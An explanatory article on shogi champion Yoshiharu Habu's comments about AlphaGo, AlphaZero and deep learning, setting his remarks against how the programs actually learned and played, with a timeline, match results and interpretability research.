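# Yoshiharu Habu on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and deep learning in board games

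## Who Habu is, and how AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned

Yoshiharu Habu (born 1970) is a Japanese professional player of shogi, or Japanese chess, in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. He turned professional in 1985, at fifteen, and in February 1996 became the first player to hold all seven of the game's major titles at once. He has won 99 major titles, and in November 2025 he became the first professional to win 1,600 official games. He has also commented for many years on programs that play board games, including AlphaGo and AlphaZero, both made by the London company DeepMind. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and AlphaZero learned shogi, chess and Go in 2017 without any records of human games.

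Habu was the first player to hold all seven major shogi titles, and he is still the only player to have qualified as a lifetime holder of seven titles. Accounts of his career often overstate the first achievement by calling him the only player to have held all seven. When DeepMind announced the full AlphaZero results, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) captioned a remark of his with the words "only player in history to hold all seven major shogi titles". This was correct in December 2018, but in October 2023 Sota Fujii took the Oza title and so held all eight major titles, including the Eio, which had been added in 2017.

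His opinion of shogi programs carries weight because of that record and because he can compare shogi with chess. He became a FIDE Master, a title of the international chess federation, in 2004, and his chess rating peaked at 2415 in February 2014. DeepMind also sought his help, and he picked ten of AlphaZero's shogi games for publication. In the full scientific paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues thank him for analysing the games. He has less authority on Go, where he is a well-informed outsider. His best-known comments on AlphaZero appeared in DeepMind's publicity.

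### Evaluation and search

A traditional chess or shogi program has an evaluation function, which scores how good a position is for one side, and a search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies.

A very crude evaluation function for shogi might count a pawn as 1 and a rook as 10, and subtract the opponent's total from the player's own. In a position that scores 0, the player can either capture a pawn or make a quiet defensive move. A captured piece leaves the opponent's total and joins the player's, so capturing the pawn raises the score to +2, while the quiet move leaves it at 0. A program that looked no further would take the pawn. But the opponent can then capture a rook, which lowers the score by 20, to −18. A program that also examines replies would therefore play the quiet move, provided that no reply to it lowers the score.

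This method, called minimax, assumes that the opponent will find the most damaging reply and chooses the move whose most damaging reply does the least harm. Alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess and shogi programs for decades, reaches the same answer with less computation. Once the program has calculated that the quiet move guarantees a score of 0, it can reject the pawn capture as soon as it finds the reply that takes the rook, without examining the opponent's other replies.

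Real evaluation functions include far more than material. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero, describes the evaluation function in the chess program Stockfish. The function turns a position into a long list of features (pawn structure, king safety, the mobility of the pieces), multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Human experts thought of the features, and the programmers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had much the same design. The first way to give a program knowledge, then, is for people to write it in.

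Shogi programs fit that description less neatly than Deep Blue does. Kunihito Hoki's program Bonanza, world computer shogi champion in 2006 and 2013, still used an alpha-beta search, but it learned the weights of its evaluation function by matching the moves of human experts. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), which compares Deep Blue, Bonanza and AlphaGo, puts the number of those weights at 50 million. So learning from human game records was already familiar in shogi when AlphaGo appeared, and AlphaGo added a deep network that found its own features.

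The older approach had not worked well in Go because the game has far more possible sequences of moves than chess, and because nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function for it. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. There are therefore very roughly 10^123 possible sequences of moves in chess and 10^360 in Go. Without a good evaluation function, a Go program could not make up for the breadth of the game by stopping its search early and relying on the score.

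### AlphaGo: human games first, then self-play

DeepMind used neural networks for both problems. In deep learning, engineers train a network of many layers on examples, adjusting millions of numerical weights after each batch, so that the network learns useful patterns itself. AlphaGo used one network to propose moves, which reduced the breadth of the search, and another to evaluate positions, which reduced its depth. The 2016 paper describes the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015.

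The policy network proposes moves by giving every legal move in a board position a probability. Silver and colleagues first trained it to predict strong human players' moves, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS Go Server, an online playing site. All the players were ranked 6 to 9 dan there. (*Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* calls them professionals, but the 2016 paper gives only their rank on the server.) On a million positions held back for testing, the network's first choice matched the human's move 57.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier system. The team then improved a copy of the network through self-play, having it play against earlier versions of itself and shifting its probabilities towards the moves that led to wins. After a day of this, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

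The value network is AlphaGo's evaluation function. Given a position, it produces a single number that predicts who will win. Training it on human games worked poorly because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same final result, so the network memorised results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore had the improved policy network play about 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. The errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

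AlphaGo combines the two networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations from the current position. At each step down the tree, the simulation follows the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of visits so far. Moves with a high P therefore get early attention, but the bonus shrinks with each visit, so the choice depends increasingly on Q. When the simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the value network scores the position, and a much faster and cruder move-picker plays the game out to the end. The program averages the two results and uses that average to update Q for every move on the path. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with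 the most visits.

AlphaGo's search used the policy network that imitated humans, although the copy trained further by self-play was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues reported that the imitating network worked better in the search, "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves". Human games therefore still shaped which moves AlphaGo considered during a match, even after the self-play training.

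The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had learned from human games too, though writers often confuse it with its successors. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) describes that version as similar in most respects to the one that beat Fan Hui. Its networks were larger and trained for longer, and it ran on 48 of Google's specialised chips. Its value network learned from fast games that the whole program played against itself, while the earlier one had learned from games played by the policy network alone. A companion article, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), states that the earlier versions of AlphaGo "initially trained on thousands of human amateur and professional games".

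AlphaGo won the match in Seoul 4–1. Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game at 1 in 10,000, and gave the same figure for Lee's 78th move in the fourth, the game he won. The formula Q + u explains how a program with human habits built into it can play such an unlikely move. A small P delays the search from trying a move but doesn't rule it out, and if the few simulations that try it keep giving good results, a high Q can outweigh the small P.

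### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: self-play alone

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games. It replaced the previous two networks with one and no longer used fast play-outs. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

That score is weaker evidence against human games than it looks, because DeepMind had changed several things at once. Silver and colleagues estimated that a better type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, and that merging the two networks added about 600 more. In a cleaner test, they trained a network of the same design purely to imitate human moves. It predicted human play better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. That test compared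 self-play with imitation alone. The closest thing to a test of human games *followed by* self-play is AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept some hand-made features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11 and was rated 5,185 to Master's 4,858. Human games were plainly unnecessary by then, but it is harder to tell from these results whether they did much harm.

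AlphaZero, two months later, applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go. Its training is a loop:

1. The network starts with random weights. For any position it gives a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v, and at this stage both are worthless. The first games are close to random play.
2. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulations of tree search, guided by the network, and the share of visits that each move receives makes up a second set of probabilities, π. It picks its move in proportion to them.
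3. The game ends, and the rules supply the result, z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.
4. The training procedure adjusts the weights so that v moves closer to z and p moves closer to π.
5. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games. The search is now stronger, so those games make better training material, and the loop goes back to step 2.

Step 4 reduces a single quantity, (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖². The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the weights θ from growing too large. Suppose that in a shogi position the network forecasts a slight advantage, v = 0.2, and gives a 10% probability to dropping a captured silver next to the enemy king. The search looks ahead and spends 40% of its visits on that drop, and the player to move later loses the game. The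 adjustment lowers the forecast towards −1 and raises the probability of the drop towards 40%. Each adjustment is tiny and averaged over thousands of positions, so one unlucky game has little effect.

The training loop improves play because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network first suggests. The network learns to choose immediately the move that had taken 800 simulations to find, and the next search starts from this improved network. The results of finished games correct the network's forecasts, since the rules determine who won. For shogi, Silver and colleagues report 24 million games of self-play in 12 hours, using 5,000 of Google's chips.

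AlphaZero learned "without human knowledge" in the sense that DeepMind gave it no human games, opening book or piece values. DeepMind did give it the rules of each game, including which pieces a shogi player holds in hand and where they may go, and matched the network's inputs and outputs to the grid of the board. It also set a maximum game length and scaled the random noise that encourages exploration to the typical number of legal moves. DeepMind trained a separate network for each of the three games, and a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

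AlphaZero also searched differently from Elmo, the 2017 world computer shogi champion, which it beat. According to the 2018 paper, it examined about 60,000 positions a second to Elmo's 25 million, using its network to choose which ones. Earlier programs that used a neural network inside an alpha-beta search had been weaker than the best hand-made programs. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because minimax carries the worst misjudgement in a line of play up to the final decision, while Monte Carlo search averages many judgements, so errors tend to cancel out.

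### The order of events

How to interpret Habu's remarks depends on when he made them. In October 2017, DeepMind announced its first Go program to reach championship strength without learning from human games. It announced its first such shogi program that December.

- **March 2016:** AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1.
- **April and May 2017:** Ponanza, a shogi program by Issei Yamamoto, wins both games of a match against Amahiko Sato, who at the time holds the Meijin title, the oldest in shogi.
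- **October 2017:** DeepMind publishes AlphaGo Zero.
- **December 2017:** DeepMind releases the first AlphaZero paper, a preprint. In the same month Habu wins the Ryuo title from Akira Watanabe, his 99th major title.
- **December 2018:** The journal *Science* publishes the full AlphaZero paper on the 7th. Two weeks later Habu loses the Ryuo title to Akihito Hirose and is without a major title for the first time in 27 years.

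## What Habu said about AlphaGo and deep learning

Habu predicted when a computer would beat a professional shogi player to within about two years. In a 1996 survey of professionals by the game's yearbook, Kunio Yonenaga answered "never", Keiichi Sanada said not for a hundred years, and Habu wrote 2015. The philosopher Ren Ino (2023) describes the survey in *AI／ロボットの倫理と哲学*, a paper on the ethics of AI that quotes Habu at length. In October 2010 a program called Akara 2010 beat the women's champion Ichiyo Shimizu, as Hitoshi Matsubara, who led its development, recalls in *プロ棋士対コンピュータ将棋*. Ponanza beat a full professional in 2013.

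In 2015, when the broadcaster NHK was planning a documentary with Habu, a producer asked him whether he could beat the machines. He compared the shogi programs of the day to the sprinter Usain Bolt, whom he might beat with luck. He said that in a few years they would be Formula 1 cars, and people would stop thinking of competing with them. Lee Sedol was less wary of AlphaGo, and admits in *8 years later* that he had expected an easy victory.

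NHK broadcast the documentary in May 2016, two months after Lee's defeat, with a title about whether AI is an angel or a devil. An English-language NHK film from the same year, *Evolving AI*, is probably a version of it. Goethe-Institut's catalogue entry for that film mentions a long interview with DeepMind's Demis Hassabis about the role of human intuition and creativity in making such programs. No comment by Habu from during the Seoul match could be found, though he may well have given one to the Japanese press. His ideas from this period are easier to date from *Jinkō chinō no kakushin* ("The core of artificial intelligence"), the book he wrote with NHK, which came out in March 2017, a year after the match and seven months before AlphaGo Zero. Translations from Japanese are the author's own.

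### Intuition and the moves a player never considers

In the passages that Ino quotes, Habu divides a player's thinking into intuition, reading and an overall view of the game. A shogi position offers about eighty possible moves on average. The player uses intuition to reject roughly 90% of them at once, leaving about eight, then reads through the continuations, using the overall view to guide the search. Habu calls the first step "subtraction", and says that recognising bad moves instantly is the most important part of getting stronger. He wrote that a program does an enormous amount of reading and picks the move with the best score, but lacks the step in which a player narrows the choice to "roughly like this".

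This is a fair description of the shogi programs he knew best. Matsubara explains that the first chess programs did try to narrow down the moves as humans do. Their programmers wrote in chess knowledge to select a few promising moves, but the knowledge was too thin and the right move was often not among them. Later programmers mostly stopped trying. Kunihito Hoki's 2008 lecture slides, *ゲーム木探索の最適制御*, explain that he built Bonanza around "full-width" search, a method from computer chess that considers every legal move.

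AlphaGo fits the description badly because its policy network does the narrowing that Habu found missing. That network imitated human players, so AlphaGo had learned from people something close to Habu's subtraction. However, AlphaGo only delays examining the moves it sets aside, whereas a human player usually never returns to a discarded move.

Habu also suggested that players and programs differ because people avoid dangerous-looking moves out of an instinct for survival. A program feels no fear, so it will play moves that people overlook. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee shows a limit of this explanation. The program had learned the human tendency to pass over such moves, but its search overrode that tendency. A program can find moves that people overlook by checking more moves, whether or not fear is why people overlook them.

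### Three routes to a strong program

On 7 July 2017, Habu discussed AI with Yuichiro Anzai, a cognitive scientist who chaired the government's AI strategy council, and Kenichiro Yamanishi, the chairman of Mitsubishi Electric. The business federation Keidanren published the conversation that October as *Society 5.0の鍵を握るAIと人の関係*. Habu told them that programs had become strong at chess, Go and shogi in three different ways. He was answering non-specialists briefly, three months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero.

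Habu said that chess programs had needed data and hardware, and that IBM had fed Deep Blue several million games between humans and made it fast enough to examine 200 million positions a second. His figure for the speed is about right. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built the machine, report in *Deep Blue* (2002) that it averaged about 100 million positions a second in sharp positions and close to 200 million in quiet ones. But Deep Blue did not learn to play from millions of games. Its builders wrote its evaluation function by hand and used a database of about 700,000 games in the opening. If a position had occurred before, the machine gave a bonus to moves that strong players had chosen and done well with.

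Habu explained AlphaGo in terms of image recognition. He mentioned the "Google cat" of 2012, a neural network that learned to respond to cats' faces from a huge number of random pictures. He said engineers had applied this technique to Go, so that the program took in a game record as a single image without considering the meaning of each move.

He was right about the kind of network. Silver, Huang and colleagues write in their 2016 paper that they passed the board to the network as a 19 × 19 image. They used convolutional layers, the standard tool for photographs, in which small filters slide across the whole picture, so a filter that has learned to detect a shape in one corner of the board can detect it anywhere else. The input was only loosely like a photograph, though. AlphaGo's policy network received 48 numbers for each point on the board, compared with three for each pixel in a colour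 photograph. Some gave the colour of the stone there, and others were calculated from the rules, such as how many empty points adjoined a group of stones or whether a certain kind of forced capture would work. The network also received one position at a time rather than a whole game record. Unlike the cat network, which learned without labels, the policy network was given a correct answer for every position, which was the move the human had played.

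Habu's account leaves out both the self-play that supplied the training games for AlphaGo's value network and the program's use of search. That October, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues showed how much search matters by measuring AlphaGo Zero's strength with and without it. Without looking ahead, the network that "sees" the board simply played the move it rated highest. It was a respectable player, with an Elo rating of 3,055, but it needed search to become superhuman, and the full program was rated more than 2,000 points higher.

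Habu said that programmers had improved shogi software by posting their programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, where others modified and reposted them. People estimated that the newest program would beat one from the year before nine times in ten. Many of the programmers were not strong players, and some were specialists in chemistry or law. They borrowed the search in their programs from the chess program Stockfish.

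Much of this is accurate. Hoki was a chemist. He said he came across the literature on computer chess in the summer of 2004, applied knowledge from his research on controlling chemical reactions to evaluating shogi positions, and released Bonanza as free software in June 2005. The version of Elmo that AlphaZero defeated in 2017 combined its own evaluation function with the search of YaneuraOu, an open-source program by another developer.

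But sharing code explains how good ideas spread among shogi programmers, not what the ideas were. The most important was Hoki's idea of learning the evaluation function from experts' games. Ponanza, too, improved rapidly once its developer introduced machine learning, according to a notice of his book in the trade magazine Bulletin JASA (2017). Habu told the Keidanren meeting that evaluation had become very refined, and gave the example that material counts for more early in a game and speed of attack for more near the end. He did not say that the refinement came from game records, and so left human games out of his account of shogi, where they had mattered a great deal. He had credited them with the rise of chess programs, though they played a small part in it.

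Habu later drew the contrast differently. In Business Insider Japan's *Shogi Master Yoshiharu Habu Reveals How Deep Learning Is Transforming the Game* (2020), an interview that seems to date from mid-2019, he said that large companies had put big money into chess and Go, while individuals had developed shogi software in a more "artisanal" way. This version is more accurate about who paid for the work, although DeepMind had also spent heavily on shogi by then.

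### The black-box objection

Anzai said at the same meeting that deep learning had contributed greatly to shogi programs and that the next task was to apply it elsewhere. Habu said the results were impressive, but nobody could see the process that led to them. People who introduce a new technology normally have to explain to its users how it works, he said, but deep learning was a black box. He said some mechanism or person would be needed to explain it properly.

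Parts of AlphaGo are easy to inspect. After any move, an engineer can list how many simulations went through each alternative, which reply the program predicted and how it scored the position at the end of the line. But the engineer can't explain the score itself, because the value network computes it using millions of weights, none of which stands for anything a player would recognise.

The black-box problem predates deep learning. Each of Bonanza's weights scores a particular arrangement of a few pieces, which makes it much easier to look up than a weight in a deep network, but adding up a great many of them still doesn't give a player a reason for a move. Issei Yamamoto, the developer of Ponanza, wrote in the book covered in Bulletin JASA that AI was turning into "black magic" and that researchers had to accept never fully understanding it. Habu told the Keidanren meeting that players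 cannot see how they think and choose, and that comparing themselves with a program makes their strengths and weaknesses clearer. Anzai replied to the black-box point that people, unlike shogi programs, think in language and can therefore explain a move. If Habu was right about how little players see of their own thinking, some of those explanations must be reconstructed afterwards.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero's chess network contains concepts that human players use, such as material advantage or king safety. For a given position, the activity in one layer of the network is a list of numbers, a. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of these numbers, w·a + b, to predict how strongly a concept applied, then checked the predictions on positions they had held back. They repeated this for each layer and for many stages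 of training. The predictions were poor early in training but later became accurate for many of the concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik also compared versions of the program from different stages. He found that it improved at valuing pieces between 16,000 and 32,000 training steps, at judging king safety by 64,000, and at telling which attacks would succeed by 128,000.

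The network is therefore less alien than the term "black box" suggests. But the method can only find concepts people have already named, and a network may contain information it doesn't use to choose a move.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not have. They took positions where AlphaZero's search clearly preferred one line of play to another, and looked for a direction v in the network's activity a such that v·a was higher along the preferred line than along the rejected one. They treated each direction as a candidate concept and kept it only if a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero chose better moves in new positions of the same kind after training on example positions. They also required the concept to be more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

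Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions. All four scored higher on the new positions, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each player saw only a few dozen positions and there was no control group, so the experiment cannot show whether the players learned the concepts or just got used to the style of the puzzles. It also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's.

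Habu had asked for a mechanism or a person that could explain the result. The grandmasters received only moves and variations, without verbal explanations, and had to work out the idea themselves. So people can extract some of what a network has learned and pass it on, at least in chess, but they cannot yet get a reliable explanation from the network for a particular move.

### Adopting moves without understanding them

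Professional players learned from programs without waiting for explanations. At the Keidanren meeting, Habu described getting stronger at shogi as polishing one's sense, the ability to tell at a glance whether a shape on the board is good or bad. He said programs show players many moves they would once have dismissed, which widens the range of what looks acceptable to them.

Yamanishi asked whether players understood why such a move was good before they played it. Habu answered that, in any deep sense, they probably didn't. He said they were learning by being shown areas they had never experienced, and would adopt whatever they could. He thought some of the moves were ones "a human couldn't play even after thinking for 100 years". He was talking about shogi programs in general, in 2017, five months before AlphaZero. In the same conversation, he said that the good ideas found among thousands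 of games between programs often turned out to be standard lines from 50 or 100 years ago. Players had rejected these lines, but the software showed that they were not so bad.

Go players were doing much the same. In May 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top player, opened a game against AlphaGo by invading a corner unusually early. Few professionals played that way, but AlphaGo often did, and Google's *アルファ碁、次の一手* reports that Ke had taken the idea from the program. Other moves are harder to learn from a program. *The Extraction of Go AI-Specific Moves that Differ From Human Sences* proposes a way to find moves in professional games that a program rates highly but people find hard to play, because this gap makes it harder for people to learn from the program.

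Habu's own taste seems to have changed less than he expected players' taste to change. In January 2022, he told Sota Fujii in their *対局というコミュニケーション* that he still found no beauty in programs' games, mainly because he could see no consistent plan over ten or twenty moves. He added that human taste might change as AI became part of the game, and Fujii agreed.

In an undated comment reported by FPCJ, Japan's foreign press centre, some time after Ponanza's victory in May 2017, he said that nobody yet knew how best to use the software or what harm it might do. By April 2026 he could describe one kind of harm. He wrote for Recruit Shingaku Soken (2026), an education research institute, that almost all professionals now use AI to prepare, and that even experienced ones make mistakes when an opponent plays something they had not prepared for. He compared it to being dropped from a helicopter 1,000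 metres up a mountain and told to climb from there, when players used to walk up from the bottom. He advised learning why a move is good and how the position came about, which he had said in 2017 that players probably did not understand.

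## What Habu said about AlphaZero and learning without human games

On 6 December 2018, seventeen months after the Keidanren meeting, DeepMind announced the full AlphaZero results and printed three sentences from Habu. He gave moving the king to the centre of the board as an example of a move that players would once have dismissed. He said some of AlphaZero's moves, including this one, went against shogi theory and seemed to a human to put the program in danger. "But incredibly it remains in control of the board," he said, and he concluded that the game held new possibilities.

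All three sentences are about how AlphaZero plays, and Habu did not mention how it learned. Silver and colleagues wrote in the same announcement that the program learned each game "unconstrained by the norms of human play". A reader who reads both remarks together can easily credit Habu with the view that human games hold a program back.

The comment was also publicity for DeepMind, which chose what to print and published it alongside equally warm praise from Garry Kasparov. But Habu had analysed the games, and DeepMind released the game records, so other players can check what he said about the king.

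### Why the king normally goes into a castle

A shogi player wins by trapping the opponent's king, which starts in the middle of the back row on a nine-by-nine board. Attacks in chess tend to weaken as pieces leave the board, but shogi players can return captured pieces to almost any empty square, so an attacker can appear beside the king without crossing the board. Players therefore usually spend part of the opening building a castle, a formation in which the king sits towards one side, away from the main fighting, with other pieces packed around it.

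The most extreme castle, the anaguma, puts the king in a corner, where it touches only three squares. If its own pieces fill all three, only a knight, which jumps, can give check until the attacker removes one of those pieces. A king in the middle of the board touches eight squares, and its owner rarely has the pieces to fill them. An opponent who has captured a bishop and a gold general can give check by dropping the bishop several squares away on an open diagonal, then drop the gold next to the king when it moves aside. The defender has to answer every check and has no time to attack.

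A castle takes many moves to build, and gathering pieces around the king leaves gaps elsewhere that the opponent can drop pieces into. A king in the centre has more squares to escape to. If it gets far enough up the board, it becomes very hard to catch, because most shogi pieces attack forwards and the opponent's pieces are then facing the wrong way.

AlphaZero's kings might wander because of how it was trained. Stockfish's programmers gave it explicit terms for king safety, and a shogi program that learns by matching experts' moves picks up their habit of castling. AlphaZero had neither influence, so an exposed king lowered its forecast of the result only to the extent that exposed kings led to losses in its own games. Even so, McGrath and colleagues found that the chess network had learned something close to king safety from results alone. Nobody seems to have run the same test on the shogi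 network.

### The ten games

Habu chose ten of AlphaZero's games against Elmo, and DeepMind published them along with a larger set of 100. There is no known move-by-move commentary on the ten by Habu or another professional, so his general remark can't be matched to a particular king move. The only description from the time is by a user, IanO, in *Alphazero news* (2018), a thread on a computer chess forum. IanO found the games "utterly impenetrable" and reported that in some of them the king walked to the middle of the board in the middlegame, returned to the corner for safety, and won.

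If that is accurate, AlphaZero's king passed through the centre on its way to a safe corner. IanO was an enthusiast, however, and did not name the games.

Habu presumably picked interesting games, so his selection also can't show how often AlphaZero played this way. Counting the wandering kings in the set of 100 games would give a better idea. Elmo was also much weaker than AlphaZero, and a strong player can get away with a bad king position against a weak one, so winning with an exposed king doesn't prove that the position was sound. The training games offer some reassurance, because AlphaZero played them against itself, an equally strong opponent, and would have dropped a habit that kept losing.

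### December 2017 and the book with Yamanaka

DeepMind released the first AlphaZero paper on 5 December 2017, in the same week that Habu regained the Ryuo title and so qualified for his seventh lifetime title. No comment of his on AlphaZero from that month has come to light. He would have had little evidence of how it played shogi, because Silver and colleagues reported its score against the shogi program Elmo in that paper, but the ten games they printed were all chess.

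In February 2018 Habu published *人間の未来AIの未来* ("The future of humans, the future of AI"), a book of conversations with Shinya Yamanaka, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on stem cells. Its second chapter is about why shogi players lost to AI. Much of the book was probably finished before the AlphaZero paper appeared, so the publication date doesn't show that Habu was responding to AlphaZero.

Habu is not known to have said, that winter or later, that human game records are unnecessary or hold programs back. In *Yoshiharu Habu and the A.I. Generation*, an October 2018 documentary translated by Hope Radel, he says that the shogi programs professionals use are undoubtedly strong but that people should not consider them "absolutely correct". He argues that each year's version soon becomes obsolete, so the current one must have flaws too. He does not mention AlphaZero in the documentary.

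Habu has continued to recommend that people work things out for themselves. In his April 2026 article for Recruit Shingaku Soken, he suggests deliberately facing unknown positions where AI is not available, and reaching conclusions by arguing with other people and making mistakes together. This advice is about how people should learn, and a program might still do better without human game records.

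### What "without human knowledge" means

DeepMind gave AlphaZero no human games, opening books or piece values. It also provided no table of solved endgames and no information about which squares suit which pieces or that an exposed king is a weakness. AlphaZero did not use the many heuristics that help an alpha-beta search decide which lines to cut short and which to extend.

People still supplied the search method, the computing power and the rules, which the search used to work out the position after each move. They also designed the encoding of the board, which Silver and colleagues describe in their 2017 paper. For shogi, the network receives 362 nine-by-nine grids. Each of the last eight positions takes up 45 grids, which show the pieces on the board, the captured pieces in hand and any repetition. The other two grids give the side to move and the move count. The output covers 11,259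 conceivable moves, including drops. The engineers kept the type of network that DeepMind had used for Go, though Silver and colleagues thought it arguably less suited to shogi, in which pawns only move forwards and some pieces can cross the whole board.

Some of this help turned out to be unnecessary, since DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2019, learned the same three games without having their rules programmed into its search. Learning from self-play was also not new to shogi. Silver and colleagues credit Beal and Smith, who in 2001 published a program that learned the values of shogi pieces entirely from self-play, starting from random values. AlphaZero extended this from piece values to the whole evaluation and the choice of moves.

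AlphaZero learned "without human knowledge" in the sense that it used no human games or strategic advice, but it did have human help. Habu's 2018 comment supports the narrower claim that shogi theory had ruled out some moves that can work. It doesn't show that human game records would have made AlphaZero weaker. Testing that would require training the same shogi program with and without them. The closest comparison, between AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, was in Go and changed other things as well.

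AlphaZero's openings suggest that the records of human games contained much that was right. In chess, it discovered each of the twelve most popular human openings by itself and played them often during training. Silver and colleagues found in 2018 that in shogi, AlphaZero often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely the other, which it departed from on the first move.

### The matches against Elmo

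DeepMind tested AlphaZero against the same version of Elmo in both papers.

| | December 2017 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's result | 90 wins, 8 losses, 2 draws | 91.2% of games won |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Elmo's processor | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Elmo's memory for storing positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |

In the 2018 match against Elmo, AlphaZero won 98.2% of the games in which it moved first. If it moved first in half the games, it won about 84% of the others, so Elmo had some chance when it moved first.

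AlphaZero trained on shogi for twelve hours. It overtook Elmo after two hours, in test games at one second per move, and accounts often give that figure as the time it took to learn the game. The training used 5,000 chips, so two hours amounted to 10,000 hours of computing, or more than a year on a single chip.

The first match drew criticism at once. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) argued that the fixed minute per move was unfair to Stockfish, whose developers had worked hard on how it decides when to spend extra time. Elmo played under the same limit. Shogi observers thought that one gigabyte of memory was too little for Elmo. They also questioned a setting that switched off the entering-king rule, which lets a player whose king has reached the far end of the board claim a win by counting pieces. That could matter against an opponent that often moves its king across the board.

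DeepMind addressed most of this in its 2018 tests. It gave Elmo far more memory, let both programs manage their own time, and added games from common human openings. AlphaZero also won two further matches by wide margins, one at the faster pace of the 2017 championship and one against Aperyqhapaq, another strong shogi program.

The question of hardware is harder to settle, because AlphaZero ran on four of Google's chips as well as 44 ordinary processor cores, while programs like Elmo are built for ordinary processors only. The best evidence that faster chips alone don't explain AlphaZero's strength is a handicap match. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time, which left it under two minutes per game plus a tiny amount of extra time per move, and it still won 46% of the games.

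The Register also complained that nobody could check the results because DeepMind had not released the code. DeepMind never released it, and Matthew Lai, one of the developers, wrote in *Alphazero news* that the program was too closely tied to Google's systems to release and that the paper's detailed pseudo-code was enough for others to replicate it. Volunteers did build a strong chess program, Leela Chess Zero, by the same method.

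AlphaZero's lead over other shogi programs was less unusual than the way it learned to play. It won about nine games in ten against Elmo, which corresponds to a lead of nearly 400 Elo points. In July 2017 Habu had passed on an estimate that the newest shogi program would beat the previous year's nine times in ten. On that figure, AlphaZero was about one year of ordinary progress ahead of Elmo. Motohiro Isozaki, who wrote the search that Elmo used, made a similar judgement after the first paper. He noted that AlphaZero's rating had levelled off at most 100 to 200 points above Elmo's and expected shogi programs to catch up within one or two years. His gap may be smaller than the match score implies because the ratings came from very fast games and AlphaZero gained more than Elmo from extra thinking time. By early 2020 there were forum reports of a newer program that beat Elmo by about as much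 as AlphaZero had, without any special chips.

### Shogi after AlphaZero

Professionals could study AlphaZero's published games, but they could not use it to analyze their own positions. Its influence on shogi probably came mostly through programmers who adopted its methods.

Strong shogi programs now come in two main types. One keeps alpha-beta search and adds a small, fast neural network. Yu Nasu introduced this network design, called NNUE, in 2018, and Stockfish later adopted it. The other type resembles AlphaZero, with a deep network guiding a slower and more selective search, usually on graphics chips. The best known example is dlshogi. Programmers generally expect the AlphaZero type to be better in the opening, where judging a position accurately matters most, and the alpha-beta type to be better in the endgame, where there is more to calculate.

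Neither type of program has displaced the other. A version of Elmo won the world computer shogi championship in 2021, four years after AlphaZero beat an earlier version. An entry based on dlshogi won in 2022 and 2023 and came second in 2024. No controlled comparison of the two types from 2025 or 2026 was found. Such results can't settle the argument about human games, because a program can copy AlphaZero's network and search but still train on games from other sources.

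It is even less clear whether professionals took up AlphaZero's king positions. Software was already changing their openings before anyone outside DeepMind could study AlphaZero's shogi games. *Yoshiharu Habu and the A.I. Generation* mentions Ponanza's unconventional first move against Amahiko Sato in 2017, a gold general to 3-8, which the professional Shota Chida later used successfully. Masayuki Toyoshima, who took the Kisei title from Habu in 2018, had played more than a thousand practice games against software.

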